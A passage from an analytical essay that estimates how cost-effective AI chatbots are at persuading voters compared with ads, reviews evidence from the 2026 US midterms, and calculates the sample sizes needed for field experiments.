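| 60% | $1.67 | $123 |

A chatbot conversation costs about 74 times as much as a view of the advertisement, so if both keep the same share of their survey effect in ordinary life, the chatbot costs about 74 times as much per voter persuaded. If the advertisement keeps 1% of its survey effect, the chatbot must keep more than about 74% of its own to be cheaper. If the advertisement keeps 14%, the chatbot's effect in ordinary life would have to be about ten times its survey effect.

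Some difference in survival is reasonable, because people can look away from an advertisement, while someone who types a reply is paying at least some attention. But 100% is generous, because Chen and colleagues counted a conversation as soon as the person had made one statement. Of the 102 conversations with the $1 reward, 29 ended after that statement, while the median participant in their survey took four turns. They acknowledge that they used the lowest estimate for the advertisement and may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

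More persuasive models, such as those that beat campaign advertisements in the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, would lower the cost per persuaded voter. But doubling a chatbot's effect would only halve that cost, far too little to make up for a 74-fold difference.

Each method can also reach only a limited number of people. By their estimates, a chatbot that talked to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active US members would win 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertisements that reached 42 million people would win 21,000 votes. The Meta figure may be too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors.

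### Would anyone notice?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. His reasoning is that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, we should be able to see it at work. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also doubts that AI persuasion will make as much difference as some people claim. He accepts that AI can change minds in experiments, but thinks persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

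The 2026 midterms seem to support them. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million promoting nearly 300 AI-generated ads, up from about $50,000 in 2024. The Democrats won decisively, as many polls had predicted. Foreign influence campaigns also struggled to reach voters. The firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles.

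This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the advertisements were fixed messages and many showed scenes too absurd to believe. It is also weak evidence about the advertisements' effect, because there was no comparison group to show whether the Republicans would have done better or worse without them.

Others think it is too early to judge. Katie Harbath, who runs a consulting firm on technology and politics, told CBS News that campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage" with AI texting. OPB reported that Convos had helped with 10 campaigns in 2025, was aiming for over 100 in 2026, and had reached about half of that target by July. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that some foreign interference may have gone unnoticed, and that the people it targeted have reasons to keep quiet.

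The survey results predict that AI texting would have almost no visible effect in 2026. If each of Vector's 35,000 conversations had a 10-point effect and 40% of it lasted, the firm would have won about 1,400 supporters across all its races. An uneventful election is therefore compatible with large effects per conversation, and it supports Simon's point about attention better than Tadepalli's claim that persuasion in studies does not carry over.

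Even a very large field experiment could miss an effect of this size. To detect a gain of 480 supporters per million voters with 80% power, researchers would need about 17 million people who received texts and 17 million who did not. They would need far fewer if they waited until people replied and then randomly assigned them a persuasive or a neutral chatbot. Detecting the 4-point effect that remains after a month would take about 2,450 people per group, or roughly 410,000 texts at Vector's reply rate, if everyone who replied also answered a later survey. This experiment would measure how persuasive the conversations are, but not whether the texts annoy people who ignore them.

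Slow adoption can't explain Kalla's result as easily, because he gave participants the covert chatbot and followed them for eight weeks. But adoption could still change how often people discuss politics with a chatbot. If the share of participants who raised the policy grew from one in ten to three in ten and the effect on each of them stayed the same, the average effect would triple.
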